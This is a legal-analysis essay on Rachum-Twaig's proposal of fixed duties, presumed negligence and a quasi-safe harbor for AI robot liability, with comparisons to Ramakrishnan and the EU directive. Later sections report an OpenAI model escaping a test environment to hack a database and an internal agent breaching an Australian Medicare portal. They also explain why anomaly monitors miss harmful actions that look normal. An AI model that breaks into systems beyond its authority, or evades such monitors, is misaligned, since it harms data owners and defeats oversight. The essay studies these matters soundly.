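# Omri Rachum-Twaig's Proposal for Presumed Negligence and Safe Harbors in Liability for AI-Based Robots

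## Why Rachum-Twaig thinks existing tort law falls short

Tort law lets people who have been harmed sue whoever is responsible and recover money. It covers car crashes, faulty appliances and botched surgery, and in the United States judges have built most of it case by case. In *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), Omri Rachum-Twaig, an Israeli legal scholar at Tel Aviv University, argues that tort law on its own cannot handle machines whose behavior even their makers cannot predict. He would keep existing tort law, add a few fixed duties for the people who design and run such machines, and presume negligence when someone fails to meet one of those duties.

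### The existing rules

The default rule for accidents is negligence. A plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the breach caused the harm. The usual test for breach is the Hand formula, from a 1947 federal decision by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. Suppose a $10,000 sensor would remove a 1% chance of a $2 million injury. The expected loss is $20,000, so a reasonable person would install the sensor. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be $2,000, and leaving the sensor out would not be negligent.

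Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful they were. American courts reserve this rule for special cases, including "abnormally dangerous activities" such as blasting.

Products liability, which applies to those who make and sell products, is a mixture. It recognizes three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specifications, such as a cracked axle in one car.
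- A design defect is a flaw in the whole product line: a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- A warning defect is a lack of instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. For design and warnings, courts mostly weigh costs against risks, much as they do in negligence.

Under no-fault insurance, accident victims collect from a compulsory policy without proving that anyone was careless, and in exchange they lose some or all of their right to sue. New Zealand, Israel and several American states use it for car accidents.

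### Robots that nobody can predict

Rachum-Twaig uses "robot" broadly, for any nonhuman agent capable of showing AI, including chatbots as well as physical machines. By "AI" he means the program that makes the robot act in a way that is "inherently, either unexplainable or unforeseeable to humans". This unpredictability comes from machine learning. In older rule-based software, a programmer could trace every decision back to an instruction. With machine learning, the designers set a goal and the program develops its own method of reaching it through repeated trials. The designers may not be able to reconstruct that method. How unpredictable the result is depends on the task, the setting, whether people labeled the training data, and whether the program keeps learning after sale.

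Rachum-Twaig thinks self-driving cars, the subject of most earlier legal writing on robots, are a poor test case. They pursue narrow goals under strict traffic rules, so much of what they do can be predicted, or at least explained afterwards. He also concedes that his definition may fit only some of the technology that existed in 2020.

Rachum-Twaig thinks these robots raise three problems for tort law. One is the range of harms they can cause. Tort law readily compensates physical injury and property damage, but other losses less readily. He imagines a personal assistant that passes its owner's medical and financial details to a stranger, and a home-security robot that mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks them in. Robots that handle money could also cause pure economic loss, which is financial loss without physical injury or property damage.

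Another problem is that a robot is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. The law does sometimes hold one person liable for what another does, as it does with employers and employees, but that liability rests on the employer's right to control how the employee works. Rachum-Twaig doubts that anyone has such control over a robot whose choices they can neither predict nor explain. He accepts that a diner that uses a robot to serve drinks may well be liable for harm to its customers, but he expects that in other cases no human will often count as the principal behind the robot's act. He draws on the work of Ryan Calo, a scholar of robot law who raised a similar worry in *Four questions*, a Stanford Center for Internet and Society interview. Calo's concern was that if a robot does something no one intended or foresaw, there may be "a victim with no perpetrator".

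This agency problem looks less serious for negligence than Rachum-Twaig suggests. A plaintiff need not treat the robot as anyone's agent, because a negligence claim can rest on the company's own conduct, such as how it trained the system, what it tested and whom it let use it. Rachum-Twaig himself expects courts to find that designers, operators and even users owe a duty of care to a robot's potential victims.

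Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presented the law as a guardrail after cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But the section creates no new liability, and defendants can still point to the fault of others. They can also raise any other affirmative defense, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and so can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

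Rachum-Twaig's argument relies mostly on the problem of foreseeability. People want AI-based robots because the robots can handle situations that nobody scripted. He argues that if designers could list every choice in advance and fix the answer, the AI would be redundant. Designers can add ground rules, such as a rule against killing, but adding enough rules to make every act foreseeable would defeat the purpose of machine learning.

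### Three doctrines

Products liability seems the obvious law for robot accidents, and Rachum-Twaig does not object to using it for manufacturing defects. Software seldom has these, since a bug is in every copy. He sees a problem when a robot works as intended and still does harm. The plaintiff must then claim that the design or the warnings were defective, and for both the Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, counts only foreseeable risks. But the buyer of a fully AI-based robot wants it to act in unforeseen ways. A court that called the design defective for that reason would be blaming the designer for failing to foresee what nobody could. If the court instead held that AI's risks are foreseeable, the designer could reply that consumers should have expected them too, and accepted them.

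Rachum-Twaig adds that the Restatement's rule covers only harm to persons and property, and that it may not cover a robot that a company runs as a service and never sells. On the second point, Ketan Ramakrishnan reports in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

Rachum-Twaig gives little attention to a rival test for design defects, under which a product is defective if it was more dangerous than ordinary consumers would expect. This matters because the test can be applied even if no one can explain the machine. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an AI sales agent commits fraud, which a consumer would not expect regardless of what happened inside the model.

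Courts weigh six factors to decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability. Rachum-Twaig thinks one clearly applies to AI-based robots, because reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. A second, that the activity is unsuited to the place, might sometimes apply, for instance if a hospital let a robot treat patients without supervision. He thinks the other four weigh against strict liability: the risk is not high, the likely harm is not great, AI will be in common use, and its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

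Rachum-Twaig's claim that these robots will do less harm than people is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can estimate what they will do. He supports the claim with an argument about self-driving cars, which he has already set aside as unrepresentative. Renee Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, starts from the same uncertainty, noting that AI's creators admit they do not know what it can do, but concludes that strict liability is the right fit. Ramakrishnan gives Rachum-Twaig's conclusion firmer legal support. Under the newest Restatement, common use rules out the "abnormally dangerous" label, and courts have generally refused to apply it to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users.

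Rachum-Twaig argues that negligence fails at breach and at causation. To apply the Hand formula, a court needs some idea of P and L, and of what precautions were available. In the earlier sensor example, if the chance of injury could be anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, the expected loss would be between $2,000 and $100,000, and the court could not tell whether it exceeded the sensor's $10,000 cost. A robot's unforeseeable act may also break the causal link between what a human did and the victim's injury.

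In the argument about breach, Rachum-Twaig conflates not knowing why a robot does something with not knowing how often it does it. Motor insurers cannot explain why a particular driver will crash next year, but they price the risk well enough from past accidents. A new robot has no such record, and one that keeps learning may stop behaving as its record suggests. So the difficulty is real for new systems but should shrink for those in wide use.

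Fault may also be easier to prove than Rachum-Twaig fears. Bryan Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that courts can infer fault from the circumstances of a robot accident, and that the detailed data logs of modern machines make this easier. (The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that some accidents are evidence of negligence.) A log can show what a machine sensed and did, but not always why a neural network chose as it did, so Casey's argument is stronger for collisions than for, say, bad advice from a chatbot.

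### Three regimes

Rachum-Twaig then puts the doctrines aside and asks whether a single regime could govern all AI-based robots.

The economic argument for strict liability is that liability should fall on whoever can best compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them. For ordinary products, that is usually the manufacturer. Rachum-Twaig argues that for AI-based robots it will often be nobody, because the designer, operator and end-user equally lack the necessary information. The economist Steven Shavell has argued that strict liability pushes people to find out about the risks they create. Rachum-Twaig replies that this information may be impossible to get for AI-based robots, in which case designers will do less than they should.

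But even when people are equally ignorant, some may be better able to learn. Designers decide how to train and test a robot and when to release it, and Rachum-Twaig's own proposal gives designers and operators a duty to monitor because they are better placed to notice trouble. History does not clearly support him either, since in at least one precedent unpredictability was a reason for strict liability. According to net.wars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026), Veronica Paternolli and Calo said at the 2026 We Robot conference that American law made nineteenth-century balloonists strictly liable because nobody could control a balloon. Railways were more disruptive but more predictable, and were liable only for negligence.

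In theory, a general negligence regime would give both injurers and victims the right incentives, but only if courts can determine how much care is enough. Rachum-Twaig thinks they often could not, for the reasons he gives when discussing breach. People would then take too little care, and trials would cost more.

Rachum-Twaig finds no-fault insurance more attractive, because it makes questions of fault, foreseeability and agency irrelevant. The European Parliament recommended a version of it for robots in 2017, with compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots. He has three objections to such a scheme. People who do not pay for the accidents they cause may take less care, although he wonders how much this matters when the robot is the one acting. Every country involved would have to join, and a single robot might have an American manufacturer, a British operator and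 a Japanese user. Insurers would also struggle to set premiums for unforeseeable harms, or to know whether the manufacturer, operator or user should pay.

The reply to his point about breach also applies to his point about premiums. His point about borders would also rule out no-fault schemes for cars, which several American states and Canadian provinces have even though cars cross state lines all the time. He does accept that such insurance could work for self-driving cars, and for medical robots in countries with compulsory health insurance.

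### What has to be foreseeable

"Unforeseeable by design" could describe the robot's act, the particular harm, or the type of harm. In Rachum-Twaig's example, a self-driving car runs a red light for no reason anyone can find. If that car hit a pedestrian and broke the pedestrian's leg, no engineer could have predicted that particular act or injury, but anyone could have foreseen that a car might run a light and hurt someone. He agrees that courts generally require only the type of harm to be foreseeable, so this example poses no special difficulty for existing law.

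A robot can therefore meet his definition without raising a foreseeability problem. Either unexplainable behavior or an unforeseeable act satisfies the definition, but neither makes the type of harm unforeseeable. He would leave existing law alone in such cases. His argument depends on the further claim that types of harm will be unforeseeable too, which he makes mainly about the future. He expects AI-based robots to be capable of almost any type of harm when they reach their "technological peak". A court would then have to either call such harms unforeseeable and leave victims with nothing, or call everything foreseeable and make people pay for harm they could not have avoided.

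Rachum-Twaig's examples do not support the first option. It is easy to foresee that an assistant with access to medical records might leak them, or that a security robot might lock in the wrong person. These cases are hard because courts are reluctant to compensate the loss, and they would be just as reluctant if the robot were perfectly predictable.

Newer technology has not strengthened Rachum-Twaig's argument about foreseeability either. Today's leading systems are built on foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can do a wide range of tasks. They are much closer to his all-purpose robot than anything on sale in 2020. But Ramakrishnan describes how their developers now test them in advance for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and harm to users' mental health. A company that has published its tests for a type of harm will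 struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. When an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database in July 2026, researchers had already been writing for more than a year about the dangers of models deployed inside AI companies. Ramakrishnan does grant that the range of possible misuse is vast and far harder to foresee than with a system built for one job.

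The second option is less bad than Rachum-Twaig argues. He is right that designers would pay for unavoidable harm under strict liability, but under negligence the plaintiff still has to show that the defendant failed to take a worthwhile precaution. If no precaution costing less than the expected harm (PL) would have prevented the injury, there was no breach. He replies that when nobody understands a robot, a court may have no precaution to assess except keeping it off the market, so every lawsuit would be about whether the whole activity should take place. That was a fair worry in 2020, but developers can now retrain a model to behave more safely, release it in stages, monitor its use and suspend accounts, and a court can assess whether they should have taken any of these precautions.

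### The case for ordinary negligence

Two articles from 2026 defend the existing rules more directly. In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Zachary Henderson (2026) argues that negligence and products liability are flexible, depend heavily on context, and have a long record of dealing with new technologies. Henderson also argues that catastrophic risks call for field-specific legislation and that insurance can fill most of the gaps where AI causes harm that is not a tort. Henderson mainly argues against strict liability for all AI harms, which Rachum-Twaig also rejects, but they disagree about how much the default rules can do. Henderson also objects that no theory of tort law could justify one system for AI and another for everything else, and a milder form of that objection might apply to Rachum-Twaig's special duties for AI-based robots.

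Ramakrishnan's defense is more qualified. He thinks negligence suits foundation models because it is general. The duty to take reasonable care can cover models that products liability may not, such as one that a company uses only internally, one that is stolen, or one that anyone can download. Negligence also lets courts consider benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A developer that had to pay for every misdiagnosis, however reasonable, might withdraw a medical chatbot that helps many more patients than it harms.

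He also argues that strict liability can lead a developer to take less care than negligence would when a disaster would cause more damage than the developer could pay for. In his example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model could cause $200 billion of damage. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk of the disaster, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so it will choose the basic measures, which have an expected cost of $60 million ($10 million plus 1% of $5 billion), over the advanced ones, at $75 million. If a negligence court required the advanced measures, the developer would take them, because it would pay $50 million and owe nothing after an accident.

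On these numbers, negligence does not give a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive measures as well, although Ramakrishnan says it does. The measures cost $200 million, but ignoring the court's standard costs only $60 million. The Hand formula plainly requires them, because spending $190 million more than the basic package costs removes $1.8 billion of expected damage. But neither rule would get a purely self-interested developer of that size to pay for them. Ramakrishnan does not rely on tort law alone, and he ends by calling for regulation before harm occurs.

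Ramakrishnan also concedes two gaps in negligence law that resemble complaints Rachum-Twaig made in 2020. Developers generally owe no duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional harm, so a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may recover nothing. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

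The other gap is proof of breach. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behavior, such as a chatbot encouraging a child's suicide, will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. He cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss a suit against a chatbot company, as early support. The court ruled only on the allegations, and the parties have since settled, so no court decided whether the company had been careless. He worries about the expense of finding the evidence, which lowers settlements and may stop some victims from suing. He would let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction, whereas Rachum-Twaig would presume it from the failure to perform a fixed duty.

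## How presumed negligence and the safe harbor work

The supplementary rules, as Rachum-Twaig calls his fixed duties, would require designers and operators to monitor their robots, build in an emergency brake, and go on supporting and patching the robots after release. Rachum-Twaig explains the rule in a few paragraphs, and a court that followed him would go through roughly these steps:

1. Does the harm raise the agency problem (no human counts as the principal behind the robot's act) or the foreseeability problem? If not, existing law applies.
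2. If it does, did the defendant meet the supplementary rules?
3. If the defendant failed to meet them, the court presumes negligence.
4. If the defendant met them, products liability no longer applies, and the plaintiff has to prove actual negligence.

He calls the protection in step 4 a quasi-safe harbor. It blocks only one kind of claim, whereas a full safe harbor would end the lawsuit.

### The robot that locks someone in

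Rachum-Twaig's home-security robot mistakes a family member for a burglar and locks them in. Suppose that a company runs robots like this in several hundred homes, and that the person locked in is the owner's adult daughter. She has a medical emergency, cannot get out and suffers a permanent injury. (Rachum-Twaig's example has no injury, but without one a court might not compensate her at all.) Suppose also, with invented figures, that:

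- monitoring all the robots for a year costs B = $40,000 and would have prevented the accident;
- the loss is L = $2 million;
- the yearly chance of such an accident, P, is either 0.5% or 5%, and nobody knows which.

If the probability of harm is 0.5%, the expected loss (PL) is $10,000, and under the Hand formula the company was not negligent to go without monitoring. If the probability is 5%, the expected loss is $100,000, and the company was negligent. The threshold is 2%, and the court cannot tell whether the true probability is above or below it. Under Rachum-Twaig's rule, the court can decide without that figure because it only has to find out whether monitoring was in place.

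A fixed rule like this will sometimes make companies buy precautions that cost more than they save. The duty to monitor wastes $30,000 a year if the true chance is 0.5% and saves $60,000 if it is 5%, so on these figures it is worth having if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the higher figure is right. A jury could do the same averaging in an ordinary negligence case, but each jury would pick its own odds after an accident, when the higher figure looks more plausible. A lawmaker could do it once, and companies would know what they had to do before they put a robot in anyone's home. That seems a better argument for fixed duties than Rachum-Twaig's claim that uncertainty defeats the Hand formula.

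The example may not get past step 1, though, because a wrongful lock-in is easy to foresee. Rachum-Twaig would then have to rely on the agency problem, and he does not make clear whether one problem is enough. He offers his framework for harms "characterized by the agency and foreseeability problems", but leaves cases to existing law if they do not raise "the agency or foreseeability problems (or both)". The second phrase could mean that a case needs both problems to qualify, or only one.

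Step 1 also requires the court to decide what was foreseeable before it can apply the fixed duties, though those duties should have made that inquiry unnecessary. Both sides would choose their position on foreseeability based on whether the company had complied with the duties. A compliant company would call the harm unforeseeable to defeat the products liability claim, while a noncompliant one would call it foreseeable to escape the presumption of negligence. The second argument would be awkward for a defendant, because the plaintiff could still sue for ordinary negligence.

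### Why these duties

Rachum-Twaig chose the duties largely because they would produce information that should help designers and operators know what risks their robots pose and how to protect people from them. He would give each duty to whoever is best placed to perform it. Strict liability is assigned on the same basis, but under his rule a defendant who performs the duty does not pay for every accident.

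In the example, a year of monitoring might show that the robots had locked in residents dozens of times, usually for a few minutes and without injury. The company could then estimate P much better and judge whether a further precaution, such as having a person confirm each lock-in, was worth its cost. If the company did nothing, a court could make the same judgment.

Rachum-Twaig expects the information to be useful beyond individual lawsuits. If monitoring shows that designers or operators understand the risks better than victims do, it might justify strict liability for some categories of robot. Monitoring might also give a company enough control over a robot for vicarious liability to apply, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongdoing. He presents the whole scheme as a temporary measure until lawmakers can reconsider whether robots should be legal persons, "presumably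 a decade or more from now".

This rationale is in tension with his case against strict liability, where he argues that designers may be unable to get the information they need, however much the law pushes them to look for it. Yet he expects them to get useful information by monitoring. The two claims are compatible if monitoring can detect trouble that nobody could have predicted. He makes roughly that distinction in *Interview with Omri Rachum-Twaig*, published by the Federmann Cyber Security Center, the Hebrew University center that supported his research. He says people can notice irregularities and react in time even if nobody can tell what will go wrong or when. But a strictly liable company would also want to notice irregularities, because it would pay for the accidents it failed to stop. Rachum-Twaig does not explain why the law should order companies to monitor when it could make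 them pay for accidents and let them decide whether to monitor.

He might have done so in the "full theoretical justification" that he said he would give elsewhere, but no later publication of his appears to contain it. Rachum-Twaig and Perl (2025), in *Human Liability in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cover only cars that drive themselves but sometimes need a human to take over. They propose a legal role of "supervisor" for the human, whose liability would depend on whether the car had given adequate alerts and data. As in the 2020 proposal, information comes before liability, but this is not a general theory of presumed negligence. In a footnote to the 2020 article, Rachum-Twaig mentions but does not develop another possible foundation, the idea that companies owe a duty of loyalty to people whose data they hold or to whom they sell connected devices.

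### The earlier version

The proposal was originally more generous to companies. Rachum-Twaig's earlier project note, *Product Liability in the Age of Connected Devices and Artificial Intelligence*, listed four possible rules: a duty of oversight, built-in emergency "back-doors", duties of instruction, and various forms of insurance. Rachum-Twaig later turned oversight into the monitoring duty and the back-doors into emergency brakes, dropped instruction and insurance, and added support and patching.

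The article's objections to compulsory no-fault schemes help explain why insurance was dropped. Instruction is also a poor fit for a robot whose behavior nobody can predict, since the writer of a manual can warn only about known dangers. Patching lets a designer respond to dangers that appear later.

The article also gives compliant companies less protection than the note did. In the note, companies that used these tools might "be exempted from liability in tort" altogether, which would give them the certainty they needed to build a business. In the article, they escape products liability, and perhaps other doctrines he does not name, but can still be sued for negligence. This is a large improvement for victims, because under the note the daughter in the example might have had no claim against a company that monitored its robots, saw them locking people in, and carried on.

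### What the article leaves open

Rachum-Twaig does not say whether a defendant can rebut the presumption. Most legal presumptions are rebuttable, but he writes that failing to follow the rules "would lead to liability" and mentions no defense. Suppose the security company did not monitor, and argues in court that the chance of an accident was only 0.5%. If the court allows the argument, it is back to applying the Hand formula, but the company now has to prove the figure. Nobody can prove it, so the company will usually lose. If the court does not allow the argument, the company loses even when monitoring would have been a waste of money, and the rule comes close to strict liability for anyone who misses a duty.

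Rachum-Twaig is also unclear about whether the presumption covers causation. "Presumed negligence" could mean only that the company is presumed careless, leaving the plaintiff to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. But he also says that the problems of agency and foreseeability will not prevent liability under his rule, and he thinks both problems undermine proof of causation, so he may intend the presumption to cover causation too. Suppose the daughter collapsed seconds after the door locked, before any monitor could have raised an alarm and brought help. If the presumption covers causation and the company cannot rebut it, the company is liable for an injury that monitoring would not have prevented. If the presumption does not cover causation, victims in less clear-cut cases have to prove what a monitor would have detected, without the records that might have shown this, because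 the company never monitored.

The American doctrine of negligence per se already deals with both questions. Someone who breaks a safety statute is negligent without further proof if the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and the victim belongs to the group it protects. Courts accept some excuses, and the plaintiff must still prove causation. Rachum-Twaig could have adopted the same limits, but negligence per se depends on a rule written by a legislature or agency, and he does not say who would write his rules.

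In the project note, Rachum-Twaig suggested either statutory duties or self-regulation. In the article he writes only of "clear rules or best practices", and says his approach differs from that of scholars who want regulators to write rules for robot design. A court can easily decide whether monitoring was in place only if someone has defined monitoring. Suppose the security company recorded every locked door but had an employee read the records once a week. Without a written standard, the court would have to use the Hand formula to decide whether weekly checks were reasonable. A standard written by the industry would make the question easy, but companies could write a weak one and gain immunity from products liability by meeting it.

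The article is also inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof after the defendant complies. In the body, the plaintiff must prove negligence, but in the conclusion Rachum-Twaig writes that abiding by the emergency brake duty "may shift the burden back to the designer". Read literally, this would make designers who built the brake prove that they had been careful, which would give them little reason to build it. The remark is probably a slip, since the article's introduction puts the burden on "potential plaintiffs", as does his separate summary in *Liability for Artificial-Intelligence-Based Robots*. Rachum-Twaig also writes, in the conclusion and in his discussion of the brake, that leaving the brake out could be a design defect under products liability. He does not explain how this fits with his general rule that failing to meet a duty leads to presumed negligence.

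### Back to negligence

A more basic objection is that the safe harbor sends the victim back to ordinary negligence, which Rachum-Twaig has already called inadequate because breach and causation are hard to prove. If the security company meets all its duties and the robot still locks the daughter in, she has to prove negligence despite that difficulty, and she can no longer bring a products liability claim.

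Rachum-Twaig replies that compliance will itself make negligence easier to prove, "at least in some circumstances", because it generates information. Casey's argument for inferring fault from the circumstances of a robot accident gives him some support, since it relies on the detailed records that modern machines keep. In the example, records of dozens of earlier lock-ins would be very good evidence that the company knew of the danger and had time to act on it.

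The reply works best for harms that build up over time. If the daughter's accident was the first of its kind, the records might show exactly when the door locked but not what the company should have done differently. In that case, it may be right that she loses, since the company had taken the required precautions and had no warning. The reply also assumes that the victim can get the records and find someone to interpret them. Rachum-Twaig proposes no new right to see them, so the victim would have to use the ordinary and often expensive process for obtaining evidence from the other side.

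Ramakrishnan warns that any liability for damages can discourage AI companies from investigating the risks of their own systems, because what they find may later count against them. Rachum-Twaig's duty to monitor counters this disincentive, though he does not mention it, because a company that does not monitor is presumed negligent. A company could still monitor halfheartedly, by setting its alarms to go off only in extreme cases, so the benefit depends heavily on how demanding the monitoring standard is.

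The immunity from products liability is harder to defend. If Rachum-Twaig is right that design-defect law does not fit AI-based robots, the immunity makes little difference to companies or victims. But if he is wrong, victims lose a good claim. Some courts judge designs by what ordinary consumers expect, and ordinary consumers do not expect a security robot to imprison their children. In those courts, if the robot counts as a product, the daughter might win today without proving that anyone was careless. Under Rachum-Twaig's rule, she could lose that claim because the company had monitored its robots, even though the monitoring did not help her.

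### Malfunctions instead of missed duties

Ramakrishnan offers a way to help victims of companies that complied. His "behavioral malfunction" doctrine would apply when an AI model behaves in a clearly flawed way. In its milder form, evidence of the malfunction would be enough to get the case to a jury. The jury could then find the company negligent without expert testimony or other proof of carelessness, but it would not have to, and the company could argue against that finding. In the stronger form, the company would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

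He suggests two ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behavior would have been a crime or an intentional tort if a person had done it, or whether it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. He has foundation models in mind, but the security robot's behavior would probably meet either definition. A guard who locked a resident in her own home could face a claim for false imprisonment, and a family would expect its robot not to do that. So the daughter could get her case to a jury whether or not the company had monitored the robot.

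Ramakrishnan's doctrine also addresses the shortage of people who can explain the data to a jury, which more data would not solve. Much of the expertise is inside the AI companies. Many outside experts used to work for these companies and may still own shares in them, and the independent organizations that test models depend on the companies for access.

The doctrine is less useful when the robot's behavior was not obviously wrong. If a financial robot loses its owner's savings on an investment that a sensible adviser might have made, there is no clear malfunction, and the owner's best evidence might be that the company failed to meet its monitoring duty. Courts could use both the doctrine and the presumption of negligence, since the first depends on what the robot did and the second on what the company failed to do.

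### The European version

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability law, combines presumptions of both kinds. It applies to products that reach the EU market or enter service from December 9, 2026, and the old law still governs earlier ones. Software counts as a product. Liability does not depend on fault, so the injured person has to prove only a defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

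Article 10 makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, give the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its own operation (Council of the European Union, 2024). This is close to a missed monitoring duty. A court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence. There is no evidence that Rachum-Twaig influenced these rules, and the recitals treat rebuttable presumptions as a common legal device.

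The directive settles several points that Rachum-Twaig leaves open. The defendant can rebut every presumption. Causation is presumed separately, once there is a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it. The safety requirements come from EU or national law, so companies cannot write their own. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. Under the recitals, machine learning can be a source of such complexity, and the claimant need not explain how the AI system works.

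The main difference is what a company gains by following the rules. Under Article 11, it has a defense if legal requirements caused the defect, for example if a regulation had required the robot to lock every door during an alarm. Otherwise, compliance does not make it immune from liability. Even if the company had met every safety requirement, the daughter could still argue that locking her in was an obvious malfunction, and the company would have to rebut the presumption or prove one of the directive's defenses.

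One of those defenses brings back something like the foreseeability problem. A company is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defense for some products. But the burden of proof is on the company, so the victim does not lose merely because nobody can explain the robot's behavior.

The directive does not cover every harm that concerns Rachum-Twaig. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. If the robot had locked the daughter in for an afternoon and only frightened her, she would have no claim under the directive. Rachum-Twaig's presumption might not help her either, because it would establish that the company was careless but would not make her fright a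 loss that courts compensate.

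## The three duties: monitoring, emergency brakes, and support and patching

Rachum-Twaig covers all three duties in under three pages. All of them rely on his distinction between noticing trouble and predicting it.

### Monitoring

Rachum-Twaig wants designers and operators to install tools that alert them, or someone else, when a robot goes wrong. The simplest tool would disable any unexpected behavior, but that would defeat the purpose of machine learning, so he prefers tools that monitor the robot and issue alerts.

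His main model is anomaly detection, which security teams use against "zero-day" attacks, those that exploit flaws the defenders don't yet know about. Older security software compares network traffic with a list of known attacks. An anomaly detector builds a profile of normal traffic and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it, so it can catch new attacks.

This is harder with robots, because people buy them to do things nobody scripted. The company in the earlier example runs security robots in several hundred homes. Suppose they perform 100,000 actions a day, one of them harmful, and the detector catches 99% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. There would be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one, and the staff would soon stop checking. The detector could also miss a harmful action that looks normal, such as locking a door, which a security robot does every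 night. And if the robot keeps learning, the detector's baseline for normal behavior has to be updated too, and may gradually shift to include harmful behavior.

Rachum-Twaig also suggests using AI to study a particular robot's tendencies and predict when it will do harm. This is compatible with his definition of AI, which requires only that humans cannot foresee or explain the robot's behavior. But if the monitoring AI predicted an accident, the company would struggle to argue that the accident was unforeseeable. The monitoring AI might also be as hard to explain as the robot, and the company would then have to defend both in court.

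Rachum-Twaig expects monitoring to help courts judge whether the victim, as well as the company, was careless. He also thinks monitoring could later support strict liability, by giving the company better knowledge of the risks, or vicarious liability, by giving the company control over the robot.

The claim about vicarious liability is the weakest, because watching a robot is different from controlling it. The claim becomes more plausible if the company can also stop the robot and change its behavior, as the other two duties would require. Even then, as Rachum-Twaig acknowledges, agency law assumes the agent is a person.

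### The duty to inform

Once a company is monitoring its robots, Rachum-Twaig says, a duty to inform potential victims "immediately follows". He compares it to the duty to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale. Under the Restatement, that duty applies if:

- the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk;
- the seller can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of it;
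- a warning would reach them and they could act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

Rachum-Twaig does not say how serious an anomaly must be before the monitoring company has to warn people about it. The duty needs a threshold, because customers who received 1,000 false alarms a day would ignore the real one. He does say that a company that detects an anomaly and has to warn people would not necessarily be liable for the harm.

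A 2026 breach of an Australian government website is a useful test of the duty, though it happened six years after Rachum-Twaig wrote. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. On June 19, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

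Under Rachum-Twaig's rules, the 83 days between the breach and the email involve two duties. For roughly the first 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach, so the problem was its monitoring. For at least the last 29 days, it knew and did not tell the agency, which looks like a clear failure to inform. OpenAI had designed and was running the agent, the agency was easy to identify, and sending an email takes almost no effort.

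According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. It now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A duty to inform people immediately would rightly rule out that excuse, because the agency could have fixed the flaw while OpenAI kept investigating. The duty should also require companies to notify someone who is likely to act, which a public tip line does not guarantee.

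A lawsuit over the delay would probably achieve little, though. An earlier warning could not have undone the breach, and would have prevented further harm only if someone else had used the same flaw in the meantime. The agency's main loss was probably the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar hypothetical under American law, in which a model repeatedly enters a database and does no damage, but the owner must spend a lot of money understanding the threat. He concludes that tort law currently gives the owner no remedy, and suggests that courts could base a new duty on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

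Regulators can impose fines without proof of loss, and Australia is moving toward this approach. Its government has accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

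### Privacy

A company that monitors a robot in someone's home also monitors the people who live there. Rachum-Twaig would therefore require "privacy by design", meaning companies would build privacy protections into the monitoring system from the start. He suggests anonymizing the data, or monitoring network traffic without revealing its readable content.

Those methods might catch a robot sending files to an unfamiliar server. They are less useful for chatbots, because the harm is in the conversation and detecting it requires reading what the user wrote. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who dies by suicide after the developer failed to install readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of distress.

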